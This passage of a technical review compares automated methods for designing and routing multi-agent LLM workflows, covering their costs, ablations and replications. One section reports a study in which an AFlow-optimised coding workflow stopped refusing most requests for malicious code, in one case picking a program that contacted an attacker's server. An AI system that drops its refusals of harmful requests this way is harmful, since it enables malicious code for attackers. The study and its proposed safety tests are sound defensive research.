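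MasRouter's savings depend on which system it is compared with. On HumanEval, it cost $0.185, 49% less than AFlow on GPT-4o-mini ($0.363). The abstract's figure of 52% comes from a comparison with AFlow on Gemini, which cost more and scored lower. But MasRouter cost eight times as much as RouterDC ($0.023) on HumanEval and scored 2.9 points higher, a difference of about four problems. On MBPP, it cost seven times as much and scored 8.8 points higher.

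Training MasRouter on MMLU cost $1.43, compared with $4.70 for GPTSwarm and $8.67 for AFlow, because MasRouter doesn't have to test each candidate workflow on a whole validation set. Raising the maximum number of agents from two to six increased the HumanEval score from 88.5% to 90.6%. Going from six to ten added little and raised the cost per query by half.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing models?

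Yue and colleagues replaced each learned choice with a random one to see how much it mattered.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | Cost on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MasRouter | 95.45 | 75.42 | $3.58 |
| Random mode | 93.84 | 72.77 | $4.48 |
| Random roles | 94.70 | 73.01 | $3.63 |
| Random base models | 93.36 | 71.08 | $4.16 |
| No cost penalty | 95.63 | 75.18 | $5.07 |

Choosing base models at random lowered accuracy the most, by 2.09 points on GSM8K and 4.34 on MATH. Yue and colleagues conclude that choosing the right model is crucial because the models differ so much. But the experiment doesn't show that the choice has to vary by query or agent. On MATH, plain calls to the four models scored between 60.3 and 74.4 and averaged 66.7, so a random choice often replaces Gemini with a much weaker model. Using Gemini for every agent would avoid this, but the ablation doesn't include that version.

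Always using Gemini would probably recover most of the loss on MATH, since one plain call to Gemini scored 3.3 points higher than MasRouter with random models and only 1.0 point lower than the full system. Weak models alone can't easily explain the two-point loss on GSM8K, because plain calls to the four models scored within about a point of one another there.

A second experiment isolates the choice of model better. Yue and colleagues kept the structure of two existing systems, a debate and a fixed network of agents, and let MasRouter choose only the base models. This mainly saved money. Costs were 12% to 25% lower than with the cheaper of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini in the same structure. Accuracy on three benchmarks was 0.2 to 1.55 points higher than with the more accurate of the two, and the largest gain is about two HumanEval problems.

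MasRouter also has an advantage in picking models because the router encodes each model's price and a written description that includes its benchmark scores. The description of GPT-4o-mini gives its MATH score as 66.09, the same as its plain-call score in the results. Even a fixed rule that used the best model for each benchmark, with one plain call per query, would have averaged 81.5, about a point more than Gemini alone.

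MasRouter seems to have underused DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, when it was added to the pool without much retraining. MasRouter's MMLU score rose from 84.25 to 85.40, but the description of DeepSeek-V3 lists a score of 88.5 for that model alone, though that score may come from different questions. MasRouter chose DeepSeek-V3 only 12% of the time, although the model's listed price was less than twice that of GPT-4o-mini.

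### Other evidence for mixing base models

*X-MAS* (2025) provides evidence for mixing models without a learned router. Its benchmark tests 27 models on five functions that agents perform in a team and in five subject areas. Assigning different models to different agents based on these results improved four existing multi-agent methods without changing their structure. The models were chosen from a table of past results, which is a natural baseline for any router. Automatic selection was left for future work.

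Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Swarms*, go further and change the models themselves. They start with ten versions of Gemma 7B, a small open model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. **Structure.** Each candidate is a table of numbers that sets how likely each model is to pass its output to each other model. The method turns the tables into acyclic graphs, runs them and scores the results.
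2. **Weights.** The method takes the best graph, fills its positions with randomly chosen models several times, and scores each arrangement. It then adjusts the models' internal weights according to how well each one contributed.

Both steps use particle swarm optimisation, which keeps a group of candidates and moves each one towards its own best earlier position and the best position found by any candidate, and away from the worst.

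Feng and colleagues measure a model's contribution by averaging the scores of the arrangements, weighted by how often the model appears in each. In their example, a model appears once in an arrangement that scores 0.42, twice in one that scores 0.71, once in one that scores 0.68, and not at all in a fourth. Its contribution is (0.42 + 2 × 0.71 + 0.68)/4 = 0.63. Unlike MasRouter's training, this method credits each model separately, but it needs a separate set of runs for every arrangement.

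Heterogeneous Swarms scored highest on 11 of 12 tasks. Its published average lead of 18.5% is relative to the best competing method on each task, and low scores inflate it. On GAIA, it scored 0.250 against the best competitor's 0.143, which matches seven and four correct answers out of 28. The average lead over the 12 tasks was 4.0 percentage points.

On some tasks, much of the improvement from Heterogeneous Swarms came from changing the models' weights rather than the structure. On GSM8K, the best single Gemma model scored 0.237, GPTSwarm 0.334, a method that adjusts only the weights 0.459, and Heterogeneous Swarms 0.481. Heterogeneous Swarms also needs access to the models' weights, so it can't use models available only through an API. Its base models were far weaker than GPT-4o-mini.

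### A different collaboration style for each pair of agents

MasRouter uses one collaboration mode for the whole team, while *SC-MAS* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) chooses a mode for each pair of agents. A programmer could debate with an algorithm designer but receive criticism from a tester. SC-MAS first selects the roles, then decides which pairs to connect and whether each pair works as a chain, a debate or a critic and author. Each agent can also use chain of thought or reflection. A neural network then uses the resulting graph to assign the base models. Unlike MasRouter's formula, it computes separate probabilities for each agent from that agent's role and connections.

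SC-MAS used the same models and roles as MasRouter and averaged 88.1, which is 2.1 points higher. On MBPP it scored 87.5%, compared with 84.0% for MasRouter, and cost 12% less. The scores for MasRouter and the other baselines are identical to those that Yue and colleagues published, so Zhao and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the methods. Some of the lead could therefore come from differences in setup.

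The choice of models matters less in the SC-MAS ablation than in MasRouter's. Choosing roles at random lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks by 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 for base models and 2.6 for connections. Random models lowered accuracy by 6.9 points on HumanEval, or nine problems, but by only 1.8 on MATH. When Zhao and colleagues added DeepSeek-V3 to the pool, the MATH score rose to 77.8%, still well below the 85.1% given in MasRouter's description of DeepSeek-V3.

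### Choosing models while the team is working

MasRouter fixes the whole team before any agent produces output. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents OI-MAS, which chooses again at each of up to four turns. One network picks the roles for the next turn from the query and the work so far, and another picks a base model for each role. The system can therefore start with a small model and bring in a large one if the draft looks doubtful.

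OI-MAS measures doubt by the probability that a model assigned to the words it wrote. Training multiplies the cost penalty at each turn by this confidence:

maximise E[ R − λ Σ confidence × C ]

The penalty for paying for a larger model is much higher when the smaller one is already confident than when it is unsure. This relies on confidence being a good sign of whether the answer is right, but a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

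Wang and colleagues reran MasRouter on a pool of three small models and Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged 70.6 over five benchmarks, compared with 78.2 for OI-MAS. A plain call to Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.7, so MasRouter gained less than two points over the best model in its pool. A debate that used only the 70B model scored 73.3, but it could not save money by using cheaper models.

The scores are consistent with test sets of only 119 questions, or 89 for one benchmark, so a single question would be worth about a percentage point. More than a third of OI-MAS's lead over MasRouter comes from MBPP, where OI-MAS scored 91.6% and MasRouter 77.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the MBPP result to a verifier that runs code. MaAS scored 88.2% on MBPP using only the 70B model, so a strong result there didn't require mixing models.

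Several other methods from 2026 make routing decisions inside a team:

- *EvoRoute* (2026) picks a model for each step from a growing record of past runs. Adding it to existing agent systems cut costs by up to 80% on GAIA and on BrowseComp+, a web-research benchmark, without lowering performance.
- *MASA* (2026) searches for a structure and a set of models together while the system is running, without any training.
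- *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) optimises the prompt and the model for each role together, and tests this on five structures.
- *LLMRouter* (2026) treats each agent's prompt as a separate query for an ordinary single-call router.
- *AgentRouter* (2026) runs several agents on a question and learns how much weight to give each one's answer.

LLMRouter's approach is the simplest because it can reuse any existing router. But a router that receives only one agent's prompt has no direct information about how the other agents will use that agent's output.

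### A fixed budget for each query

The weight λ is an awkward way to control spending because users can't tell from it what a query will cost. *MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) takes a budget B in dollars instead. It adds one agent at a time, choosing its role, base model and incoming links, and runs that agent before deciding on the next. After each call, it subtracts the actual cost from the budget. It then rules out any model too expensive for the remaining budget and limits the length of the next answer. At least 99.98% of queries stayed within their budgets.

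MeterRouter first learns structures by imitating successful runs, then uses reinforcement learning with the reward

R − 0.05 × C/B

A correct answer earns 0.95 if it uses the whole budget and 0.99 if it uses a fifth of it. Correctness therefore matters far more than cost, as long as the cost stays within the budget.

Xu and colleagues compared MeterRouter with MasRouter on three newer models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and the larger MiniMax-M3. The table shows their results alongside the two earlier comparisons. Each row uses different models and benchmarks, so only scores within a row are comparable.

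| Tested by | Best plain call | Best debate with one model | MasRouter | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 80.5 | 79.9 | 85.9 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 68.7 | 73.3 | 70.6 | 78.2 (OI-MAS) |
| Xu and colleagues | 62.5 | 66.7 | 66.8 | 66.7 (MeterRouter) |

MasRouter beat debate by six points in the original experiments, but in the two later tests it matched debate or scored lower. In Xu and colleagues' test, MasRouter scored 0.08 points higher than MeterRouter, but its scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.7 points over three training runs. The costs differed much more clearly, at 1.4 cents per query for MasRouter, 1.0 cent for debate and 0.26 cents for MeterRouter.

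A plain call to gpt-oss-120b cost 0.19 cents, and MeterRouter scored 4.2 points higher for about a third more money. On a tight budget of half a cent, however, MeterRouter scored 61.4, about a point lower than a plain call, while spending slightly more.

### Comparing random models with the best fixed model

Xu and colleagues ran the experiment that is missing from the MasRouter ablation: they trained their router with gpt-oss-120b in every role.

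| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full MeterRouter | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b for every agent | 63.5 |
| Random base models, no reinforcement learning | 57.3 |

Choosing models at random lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, but using one good model throughout lowered it by only 3.2. The random version also lost whatever the router had learned about structure through reinforcement learning, so the two losses aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they show how misleading it can be to compare a router with random choice. If the same ratio held for MasRouter on MATH, choosing models would add about 1.5 points there instead of 4.3.

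Model choice accounts for more of MeterRouter's gain over a single agent than graph building does. Chain of thought with gpt-oss-120b scored 63.0. MeterRouter's learned graphs added about half a point on the same model, and the freedom to choose models added another 3.2. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain to graph building, because forcing the router to use a fixed chain or complete graph lowered accuracy by at least seven points. But with gpt-oss-120b, the chain scored 59.3 and the complete graph 58.2, both below a plain call to the model.

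Much of that choice seems to depend on the type of task. When limited to four agents, MeterRouter used gpt-oss-120b for about 92% of agents on a set of mathematics problems, whatever the budget. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it used MiniMax-M3 for 93% of agents once the budget reached half a cent. In plain calls, gpt-oss-120b was also well ahead on mathematics, and MiniMax-M3 was slightly ahead on MMLU-Pro. An engineer could get part of the benefit by choosing one model for each type of task, as Lee found for single calls.

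## What must already be known before these methods can run?

Before GPTSwarm, AFlow or MasRouter can look for the best workflow, someone has to supply problems with known answers, a program that can score new answers, and some of the parts that the workflow will contain. The methods also assume that later queries will resemble the ones used for tuning.

### What the methods require

The number of scored examples varies widely. AFlow used about 33 problems to choose a workflow for HumanEval and 119 for MATH, while MAS-GPT used more than 11,000 queries. *A²Flow* (2025), which builds on AFlow, tuned its workflows on 33 tasks for a household simulation and 20 for a game. Small sets take less computation, but the result depends more on chance.

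The scoring has to be automatic because a search produces so many answers. On MATH, 20 rounds of five runs on 119 problems produce 11,900 answers. Mathematics and code suit automatic scoring well, since a program can compare a number or run a test. Yue and colleagues' survey lists other signals, such as preferences between answers and written feedback on a run, but these are less reliable. In AFlow's novel-writing test, for example, the score GPT-4o gave the blank template was far too high.

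*Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) presents a method that needs no labelled examples because it optimises a workflow while the workflow runs. Every task therefore has its own optimisation cost, which the experiments include in that task's total.

Even with good scores, a workflow found by search can fail on new kinds of query, as AFlow's MATH workflow did outside mathematics. The user's priorities also have to stay the same. According to *MoFlow*, changing the balance between goals requires a new search with AFlow or ADAS, or retraining with MaAS.

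People usually list by hand the parts a workflow can use, such as AFlow's operators or MasRouter's roles and collaboration modes. Some parts have further requirements. For example, AFlow's Test operator works only on problems that come with tests. A²Flow generates its operators automatically, and on DROP with GPT-4o, its workflows scored 1.62% higher than AFlow's at about half the running cost, so a hand-written list may not be essential.

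The optimiser model must also be able to write working designs. *MermaidFlow* (2025), a method that edits diagrams instead of code, reports that only about half of AFlow's programs ran when GPT-4o-mini wrote them. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o as MermaidFlow's own optimiser raised accuracy from 92.9% to 94.7% on HumanEval and from 92.4% to 93.9% on GSM8K. Current models should meet this requirement more easily.

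The table compares the requirements of seven methods. Two start from a workflow that people already know, at least in part. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (Chen, Davis et al., 2025) introduced LLMSelector, which assigns a base model to each step of a fixed workflow. *FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu et al., 2026) introduced FlowScout, which builds a workflow from records of past work.

| Method | Scored examples | Parts supplied in advance | Base models | Job of the optimiser or helper LLM | What the method chooses |
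|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | Tasks with a score | Complete agents | One | Rewrites prompts | Links, prompts |
| ADAS | Validation set | Starting agents | One | Writes new agents | The whole program |
| AFlow | A fifth of each benchmark | Seven operators | One | Edits the program | Structure, prompts |
| MaAS | Training queries with answers | Operators | One | Revises operators | Operators for each query |
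| MasRouter | Training queries with answers | Roles and modes | Four, with descriptions | None | Mode, roles, models |
| LLMSelector | Half of each dataset | The whole workflow and its prompts | Ten | Grades each step | A model for each step |
| FlowScout | 116 to 654 past records per subject | Tools, prompt templates | One | Edits the graph | Structure, tool calls, prompts |

### When people already know the workflow

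Many organisations have a written procedure for the work they want to automate. To handle an insurance claim, for example, a clerk reads the form, checks the policy, calculates the payment and writes a letter. If a system follows the same four steps, an engineer only has to choose a prompt and a base model for each one.

The engineer can also score the steps separately. A program can compare the policy number from the first step with the number on the form, and the payment from the third step with past payments. With three prompts and five models, each step has 15 options, so the four steps have 15⁴, or 50,625, combinations. Testing each step separately takes only 60 trials. The separate scores can be misleading if the steps interact, for instance if the first step extracts the right facts but in a format that causes errors in the next step.

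*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares a known procedure with a searched one in remote sensing, the analysis of satellite images, where an analyst has to obtain and correct an image before measuring anything in it. The paper's system, EarthAgent, has three layers of agents, which from bottom to top obtain and correct images, analyse them and interpret the results. An LLM picks the agents from the top layer down, and the agents then work from the bottom layer up.

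Each system had to list the tools for a task in the right order. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini and were tested on 996 tasks, and AFlow had another 248 tasks to learn a workflow from. EarthAgent scored an F1 of 0.63 for choosing the essential tools, compared with 0.57 for a debate and 0.44 for AFlow. AFlow's plans matched the overall structure of the reference plans as closely as EarthAgent's did (both scored 0.68), but they left out more of the essential tools. On a sample of 70 tasks, removing EarthAgent's layers lowered its F1 from 0.62 to 0.39.

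The benchmark probably favours EarthAgent. The researchers had an LLM draw graphs of which tools depend on which, used paths through the graphs as the correct plans, and wrote questions to fit them. EarthAgent's layers come from the same kind of graph. The test also covered only the plans, so it doesn't show which system would have produced better analyses.

### Choosing a model for each step

LLMSelector takes a fixed workflow, a list of base models, questions with correct answers, and a budget. It then assigns models to one step at a time:

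1. Pick the next step in the workflow.
2. For each training question, try every model in that step while keeping the other steps unchanged, and note which model does the step best.
3. Combine the results by taking the assignment that is best for the largest number of questions.
4. Repeat until a full pass through the workflow changes nothing or the budget runs out.

A six-step debate with ten models has a million possible assignments of models to steps, but one pass tests only 6 × 10 = 60 options per question.

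Because the training data contain no correct outputs for individual steps, an LLM grades them. It sees the question, the correct answer, and the input and output of every step, and judges whether the step did its job. LLMSelector scores a model in step i as

pᵢ = grade from the LLM + γ × score of the final answer

where γ (gamma) sets the weight of the final answer.

A synthetic task shows why the step's own grade matters. The first step finds one entry in a table of 200, and the second solves the sum in it, such as 48 + (10.9 > 10.11), where a true comparison counts as 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always found the right entry but got the comparison wrong, while Gemini 1.5 Pro got the comparison right but often picked the wrong entry. If the search starts with GPT-4o-mini in both steps, moving Claude into the first doesn't raise the final score, because GPT-4o-mini still gets the sum wrong. A search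 based only on final scores therefore has no reason to keep the change. LLMSelector's grading LLM gives Claude credit for finding the entry, so the search can keep Claude in the first step and later put Gemini in the second. It found this pair after trying 10 of the 25 possible assignments.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, LLMSelector finds the best assignment of models to steps for the training questions. The ranking of models for one step must not depend on the models used in other steps, and a better model in one step must never make another step worse. Each question must also have a unique best assignment. Since an answer can only be right or wrong, this means that exactly one assignment answers each question correctly. Real questions rarely meet this last condition, because many assignments can solve an easy question, so the evidence for LLMSelector comes from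 its test results.

| Workflow and task | Best single model | GPT-4o with optimised prompts | LLMSelector | Lead over best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement, predicting a program's output | 89 | 87 | 95 | 6 |
| Self-refinement, writing with required words | 75 | 71 | 84 | 9 |
| Debate, short factual questions | 21 | 22 | 28 | 7 |
| Debate, checking claims | 65 | 68 | 70 | 5 |
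| Find and solve, sums in a table | 30 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Find and solve, second synthetic task | 44 | 0 | 100 | 56 |

LLMSelector led by 5 to 9 points on the first four tasks, which give a better idea of the benefit than the two synthetic ones, where most single models fail completely. The published gain on the writing task is 11 points, but the scores differ by 9, or about nine questions in a test set of 100. These results are stronger evidence for mixing models than MasRouter's comparison with random choice, because the baseline is the best single model for each task.

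Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing models helps more than optimising prompts, but they optimised prompts only for GPT-4o. Optimisation raised GPT-4o's score on the writing task from 44 to 71. Llama 3.1 405B scored 75 without it, so part of LLMSelector's lead comes from having access to better models for the task. They didn't test optimised prompts and mixed models together.

### Building a workflow from past records

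FlowScout is for organisations that have done a task many times but never written down a procedure. Each of its records contains a query, a good answer, and a log of the tools that produced it.

FlowScout first uses process mining, which works out a common procedure from logs of past work. If most logs show a search followed by two lookups in parallel, the first workflow arranges its tool calls the same way. FlowScout then adds a model call at the start to plan the work and one at the end to write the answer. An optimiser model edits this workflow for up to 30 rounds. It uses a tree search that, unlike AFlow's, counts visits and passes each result up to all earlier versions.

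The search gives equal weight to the quality of the answer, which an LLM judges, and the correctness of the tool calls:

correctness = matching calls in the right order / the larger of the two numbers of calls

The two numbers are how many calls the record contains and how many the workflow made. If the record has two calls and the workflow makes both plus an unnecessary third, the workflow scores 2/3. The rule also penalises a workflow for making a different set of calls that would have worked equally well, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge.

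They tested FlowScout on queries about finance, sports, travel and weather, with GPT-4o-mini running the workflows. ReAct served as the single-agent baseline.

| Method | Correct tool calls | Answer score | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process mining alone | 0.10 | 0.16 | – |
| ReAct | 0.39 | 0.63 | 11.4 |
| AFlow | – | 0.62 | 18.4 |
| FlowScout | 0.75 | 0.74 | 22.8 |

Over ten runs of the same queries, FlowScout's answer scores also varied 62% less than ReAct's and 28% less than AFlow's, relative to each method's average score.

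The comparison with AFlow has a weakness, because AFlow's workflows only called models and never used a tool. They still scored about the same as ReAct, which could look up real data. Two of the four qualities the judge scored were relevance and clarity, which an answer can have without containing correct data. The improvement in tool calls is therefore better evidence for FlowScout than the improvement in answer scores.

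On the finance queries, the search did better when it started from the workflow mined from the old records, but that workflow was far from finished. Its answers scored 0.21 before the search and 0.73 after it. A search of the same length that started without the mined workflow reached 0.56.

The finished finance workflow still scored 0.68 when the researchers replaced its tools with similar ones it had not used before. With Qwen3-32B in place of GPT-4o-mini, the workflow scored 0.72 and AFlow's scored 0.46. People had checked the records, so they were unusually clean, and no task needed more than six tool calls. Records from an ordinary workplace would probably contain more mistakes and longer procedures.

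### When a search pays for itself

A search costs money before it saves any. If the new workflow gives answers at least as good as the old one's for less money, the number of queries needed to recover the cost is

n = design cost / saving per query

On about 131 HumanEval test problems, AFlow's workflow cost $0.05 and self-consistency cost $0.18, a saving of about 0.1 cents per query. The table applies this saving to search and training costs from several studies. Because the tasks differ, it shows only the rough scale.

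| Method and task | Design cost | Queries needed at 0.1 cents saved per query |
|---|---|---|
| MasRouter, MMLU | $1.43 | 1,400 |
| AFlow, one kind of logic puzzle | $2.56, plus optimiser calls | 2,600 |
| AFlow, MMLU | $8.67 | 8,700 |
| AFlow, MATH | $22.50 | 22,500 |
| AFlow, remote sensing | about $44 | 44,000 |

Li and colleagues spent the $44 on a single AFlow search for the comparison with EarthAgent. The puzzle figure comes from experiments by Cadet and colleagues, who paid $0.0064 to run a workflow on one puzzle and, in each search, ran 20 workflows on 20 puzzles each. Their total of about $4,454 for 1,740 searches equals the cost of these runs alone, so it appears to leave out the GPT-5.4 calls that edited the workflows.

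AFlow searches differ in cost mainly because they use different numbers of runs. A full search with AFlow's original settings runs workflows 100 times on every validation problem, while Cadet and colleagues ran each workflow only once per puzzle. With 33 validation problems, the original settings require 3,300 runs. If each run cost as much as a run of the final HumanEval workflow, the total would be about $1.26, plus the cost of the optimiser's calls. The saving over self-consistency would cover the cost of the runs after about 1,300 queries.

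Stopping the search early can reduce token use further. Wang and colleagues found that the number of tokens AFlow used for evaluation kept growing with each round, while test scores soon levelled off and sometimes fell.

A workflow usually costs more to run than a plain call, so its better answers have to save enough money to cover the difference. On HumanEval, AFlow raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points and added at most 0.04 cents per query. If each wrong answer costs 10 cents to fix, the workflow saves 0.77 − 0.04 = 0.73 cents per query, and even a $44 search pays for itself after about 6,000 queries. If each wrong answer costs a dollar, the search pays for itself after fewer than 600.

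El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, measured the break-even point for ADAS-style searches. GPT-4o designed the agents over 30 rounds, and GPT-3.5 ran them. The researchers asked when a correct answer from the designed agent would become cheaper, on average, than one from the best of seven hand-designed agents. Their definition leads to

n = D / (c₀ × a/a₀ − c)

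where D is the design cost, c₀ and a₀ are the cost per query and accuracy of the hand-designed agent, and c and a are those of the new one. If cost rises by a larger proportion than accuracy, the bottom of the fraction is negative and the search never pays for itself.

The break-even point was about 15,000 queries on both DROP and MMLU. A service with 1,000 queries a day would reach it in about two weeks. This result held only for a version of the search that generated new designs without using earlier ones. The standard ADAS version did not break even on any of the four benchmarks, and its design cost rose with each round as the archive in its prompt grew.

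On the other two benchmarks, no version broke even at any number of queries. On graduate-level science questions, the version that did not use earlier designs raised accuracy from 30.0% to 31.3%. On MGSM, it raised accuracy from 38.4% to 51.8%, a relative gain of 35%, so the designed agent must have cost at least 35% more per query. Someone who needs correct answers might still prefer the designed agent. El and colleagues note that cost per correct answer is most useful where a reliable checker can identify correct answers, because a user can then run a cheap agent several times.

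A new base model or a change in the queries can require another search, so an organisation should count only the queries it expects before the next such change.

### What the score leaves out

A search keeps any change that raises its score, even one that makes the workflow worse in a way the score doesn't measure. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a workflow that AFlow had optimised for programming became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

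One experiment began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval problems. The resulting workflow wrote three drafts and used the Ensemble operator to choose one. The experiment then tested both the single call and the workflow on 160 requests for malicious code from RedCode-Gen, a safety benchmark.

| | Single call | AFlow's workflow | AFlow's workflow with a safety instruction |
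|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HumanEval validation problems | 81.6% | 93.3% | – |
| Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Refusals fell from 58 requests to 9, a drop far too large to be chance on these prompts. HumanEval contains no harmful requests, so AFlow's search did not select for preserving refusals. Shao and colleagues found that the Ensemble step tended to choose the more detailed draft, which could be the more harmful one. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating this.

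Any similar ensemble might have the same problem. If each draft refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. The drafts were probably not independent, because the temperature was only 0.1, so the choice of draft or changes to the prompts may also have contributed. The experiment didn't include a hand-written ensemble for comparison, so it can't show whether the search itself caused the problem. It also covered only one search with one model, and that model complied with most of the harmful requests from the start.

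The safety instruction in the last column, which told the Ensemble step to avoid unsafe solutions, restored less than a quarter of the lost refusals. An instruction at that step can't help much if all three drafts are harmful, and engineers can add it only after they know which step causes the problem.

### Adding constraints to the search

The constraints in MermaidFlow's "safety-constrained" search concern whether a workflow can run. MermaidFlow represents workflows in Mermaid, a simple language for drawing diagrams, and gives every step a type that determines what can connect to it. For example, an Ensemble step must have several inputs, and a Test step can appear only in programming workflows.

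In each round, an optimiser model produces four new diagrams by changing an earlier one or, less often, combining two. A checker rejects any diagram that breaks the rules and triggers a replacement. An LLM picks the most promising of the four, and only that one is translated into Python and run on the validation problems.

With GPT-4o-mini as the optimiser model, more than 90% of MermaidFlow's workflows produced working code, compared with about 50% of AFlow's. MermaidFlow averaged 80.8 over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, against 79.4 for MaAS and 78.7 for AFlow. Its largest leads over AFlow were 2.8 points on HumanEval (about four of 131 problems) and 2.6 points on MATH (about 13 of 486). The constraints may not explain all of these differences, because MermaidFlow also considers four candidates per round and can combine earlier workflows.

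None of these rules would have prevented the loss of refusals in the experiment by Shao and colleagues, because three drafts followed by an Ensemble step make a valid diagram. MermaidFlow's evaluation didn't include harmful requests.

A more direct remedy is to include such requests in the evaluation. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests on every modified part of a system before it is used. For a HumanEval search with AFlow's original settings, checking the final workflow on all 160 RedCode-Gen requests would increase the number of runs by about 5%. Counting refusals during the search as well would require more runs, but AFlow could then reject a workflow that gains accuracy by answering requests it should refuse.

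## Do the reported gains reappear when others run the same methods?

AFlow is the easiest method to check because several groups have run it with the same base model, GPT-4o-mini. Its workflows usually beat a plain call to the model, but the average gain was smaller than in the original experiments. On any one benchmark, the gain differed by five to eight points between groups.

### Three measurements of AFlow's gain

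The table compares Zhang and colleagues' original results with two reruns. One is from *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), which introduced OneFlow, a method that looks for workflows a single agent can run. The other is from Yue and colleagues' MasRouter experiments. Each cell gives the scores for a plain call and for AFlow, then the gain in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Original AFlow paper | OneFlow paper | MasRouter paper |
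|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 87.0 → 94.7 (+7.7) | 89.1 → 90.1 (+1.0) | 85.7 → 90.1 (+4.4) |
| MBPP | 71.8 → 83.4 (+11.6) | 72.6 → 78.8 (+6.2) | 72.2 → 82.2 (+10.0) |
| GSM8K | 92.7 → 93.5 (+0.8) | 87.0 → 93.6 (+6.6) | 93.2 → 92.3 (−0.9) |
| Average gain | +6.7 | +4.6 | +4.5 |

The MaAS paper reports a fourth set of scores, with gains of 3.8, 9.9 and 3.7 points on the same three benchmarks. MBPP is the only benchmark on which every group found a large gain. It is also one of the benchmarks where AFlow's workflows can run their drafts against tests.

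On HumanEval, the results differ mainly in AFlow's own score, which was 94.7 in the original paper and 90.1 in both reruns in the table. That gap is about six problems on a test set of 131. On GSM8K, AFlow's scores are all within 2.5 points of one another, but the baseline, a plain call, scored about 87 in two of the four papers and about 93 in the other two. The 6.6-point gain is therefore due more to a weak baseline than to a good workflow.

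A badly chosen prompt or a strict answer format may have lowered that baseline's score. In the OneFlow experiments, voting among five answers raised the GSM8K score from 87.0 to 92.6, even though the five answers should have been nearly identical at temperature 0. In the original AFlow experiments, voting made no difference.

AFlow's lead over self-consistency held up better than its lead over a plain call. Across five benchmarks, the lead over self-consistency averaged 4.0 points in the original experiments and 3.3 in the OneFlow experiments. These averages exclude MATH, where self-consistency scored only 37.7 in the OneFlow experiments, almost 14 points below a plain call, which looks like a fault in the setup. The same OneFlow table also gives debate and chain of thought identical scores on five of six benchmarks, possibly because of a copying error.

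### What the groups did differently

| | Original AFlow paper | OneFlow paper | MasRouter paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Not named in the main text |
| Temperature of GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| HumanEval test problems | About 131 | About 131 | Probably 161 |
| MATH problems | 617 of the highest difficulty | Not specified | 519 of mixed difficulty |
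| MATH, plain call → AFlow | 48.6 → 56.2 | 51.3 → 55.6 | 66.1 → 73.4 |

The OneFlow experiments used Claude 4 Sonnet, the newer and stronger of the two optimiser models, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain their lower HumanEval score. Temperature could matter more, but no group varied only the temperature, so its effect on these gains is unknown.

In the MasRouter paper, the HumanEval scores for the plain call and AFlow match whole numbers of correct answers out of 161. A test set of 161 problems would leave only three of the benchmark's 164 for AFlow's search. AFlow's workflow may have come from an earlier search, or some problems may have been used in both the search and the test.

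MATH scores can't be compared directly because the original experiments used hard problems and the MasRouter experiments used a mixed set. AFlow gained similar amounts over a plain call, 7.6 points in the original experiments and 7.3 in the MasRouter experiments, but the first gain removed 15% of the plain call's errors and the second removed 21%.

Some scores published for AFlow don't come from a new search. *MetaAgent-X* (2026) reuses the best workflow that AFlow's developers reported or released for each type of task. *EvoMAS* (2026) uses a vote among three answers, described as AFlow's strongest setting. With three different base models, this setting scored 3.0, 1.5 and 1.3 points higher than a single agent on BBEH-Mini, a small set of hard reasoning problems. These figures measure how well a particular workflow performs, and a new search might find a better or worse one.

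Even a new search gives only one of many possible results. *Agent-UCT* (2026) compared AFlow with a rival search method in five pairs of searches on a question-answering task. With a budget of 16 million weighted tokens, the rival won three pairs and AFlow won two, so a single pair could have favored either method. With 24 or 32 million, the rival won all five. Cadet and colleagues also ran each of their AFlow searches five times, but most comparisons rely on one search per benchmark.

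### Reruns of GPTSwarm, MaAS, ADAS and MasRouter

MaAS led AFlow by 1.3 points in the original MaAS experiments. The lead was smaller in two later reruns, at 0.5 points in *HierFlow* and 0.2 points on one base model in *FlowMAS* (2026). Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had a reason to look for weaknesses in MaAS and AFlow, but no obvious reason to favour one over the other. AFlow's lead over ADAS reappeared in both reruns, at 7.3 and 8.4 points, down from 13.1 in the original AFlow experiments.

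GPTSwarm's lead over a plain call partly reappeared. In the MasRouter experiments, GPTSwarm averaged 81.6 over five benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, and a plain call averaged 79.0. A complete graph, which needs no learning, averaged 81.1. Most of the gain therefore came from using several agents, and at most half a point came from learning which ones to connect.

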